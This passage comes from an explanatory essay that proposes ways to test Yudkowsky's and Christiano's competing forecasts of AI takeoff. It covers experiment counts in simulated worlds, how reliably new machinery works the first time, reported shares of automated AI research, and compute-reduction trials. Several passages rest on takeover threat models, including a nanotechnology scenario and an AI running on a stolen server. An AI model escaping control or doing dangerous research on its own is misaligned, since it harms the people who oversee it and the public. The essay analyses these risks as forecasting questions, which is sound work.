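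Simulated worlds with invented laws of physics, which no model could have read about, would be a better test than language of the scientific reasoning in Yudkowsky's story about the flickering stars. Researchers would count how many experiments each AI and a team of scientists needed before they could predict what happens next. Yudkowsky should expect the AIs to need far fewer experiments than the scientists as the models become more capable. Christiano, who expects early AIs to rely more on speed and low cost, should expect a smaller difference at first.

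If the most capable models still needed about as many experiments in a simulated world as people do, Yudkowsky could say that none of them was superintelligent yet. If they needed a hundredth as many, Christiano's defenders could say that a simulated world, unlike a living cell, has exact rules and clean data. That objection wouldn't apply if AIs also needed a hundredth as many experiments in real laboratories, on questions that existing data couldn't answer.

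### Physical technology that works the first time

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario requires complicated new machinery to work after few or no failures. To test whether AIs are approaching this ability, researchers could record an AI's design and predictions before building anything, then count the failed attempts.

Whether a machine works the first time depends heavily on how many new parts it has and how reliable each one is. If it has 100 new parts and each independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is about one in 38,000. If each has a 99.9% chance, it is about 90%. The better of the two Claude results in protein design, 26.7%, was for single proteins with one job. At that rate, ten independent proteins would all work the first time in about two of every million attempts.

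People sometimes get complicated machines right at the first full test. The plutonium bomb worked in July 1945, but physicists had spent many months testing its components. Christiano expects an AI to test components first as well, so success at the first full test supports Yudkowsky only if the AI skipped the component tests.

After a series of failures, Yudkowsky could again say that the AI wasn't intelligent enough, or that a better one would have chosen parts with wider safety margins. After one success, Christiano's defenders could attribute it to luck or to a field that people had already measured thoroughly. Neither explanation would plausibly account for several machines made of unfamiliar parts, each working inside living cells without prior testing. Even then, they could ask how much compute the AI had used to design them.

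### The size of the first automated researchers

Some evidence about automated AI research already exists. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise this work. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

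Both companies are reporting on themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on an earlier Claude model the research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the original researchers rejected both results.

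Anthropic's figure also implies a smaller speedup than it may seem to. If AIs did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AIs would have to do 90% of the work to make research ten times as fast.

So far, these systems have come from companies with very large clusters, and they did a small share of the work before they did a larger one. Christiano expected both, although a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is quick. Yudkowsky can answer that the richest companies would probably be first whatever method they used, and Byrnes that language models aren't the kind of AI he means.

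Yudkowsky's explanation for the heavy use of compute becomes easier to test as AIs take over more of the research, because outsiders can check whether the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls much faster than before. If it fell by a factor of 1,000 in a year, Christiano's defenders could still say that large clusters came first, as they predicted. But they would have a harder time arguing that people could make good use of the short interval before much smaller clusters caught up.

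A company could give identical groups of research agents the full amount of compute for experiments, a tenth of it or a hundredth, and measure how quickly each group improves a standard model. If large clusters are essential, the groups with less compute should fall far behind. If Yudkowsky is right, the gap should shrink as the agents become more intelligent.

If agents with a hundredth of the compute made half as much progress, an AI on a stolen server would look much more dangerous. If AIs clearly better than every human researcher tried for years to reduce the need for compute and still depended on data centres, Yudkowsky could no longer attribute that need to human limitations. The experiment is also risky, because it could show a company how to do dangerous research with very little compute. The company would then have good reason to publish the result without the method, which would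 make the result hard for anyone else to check.
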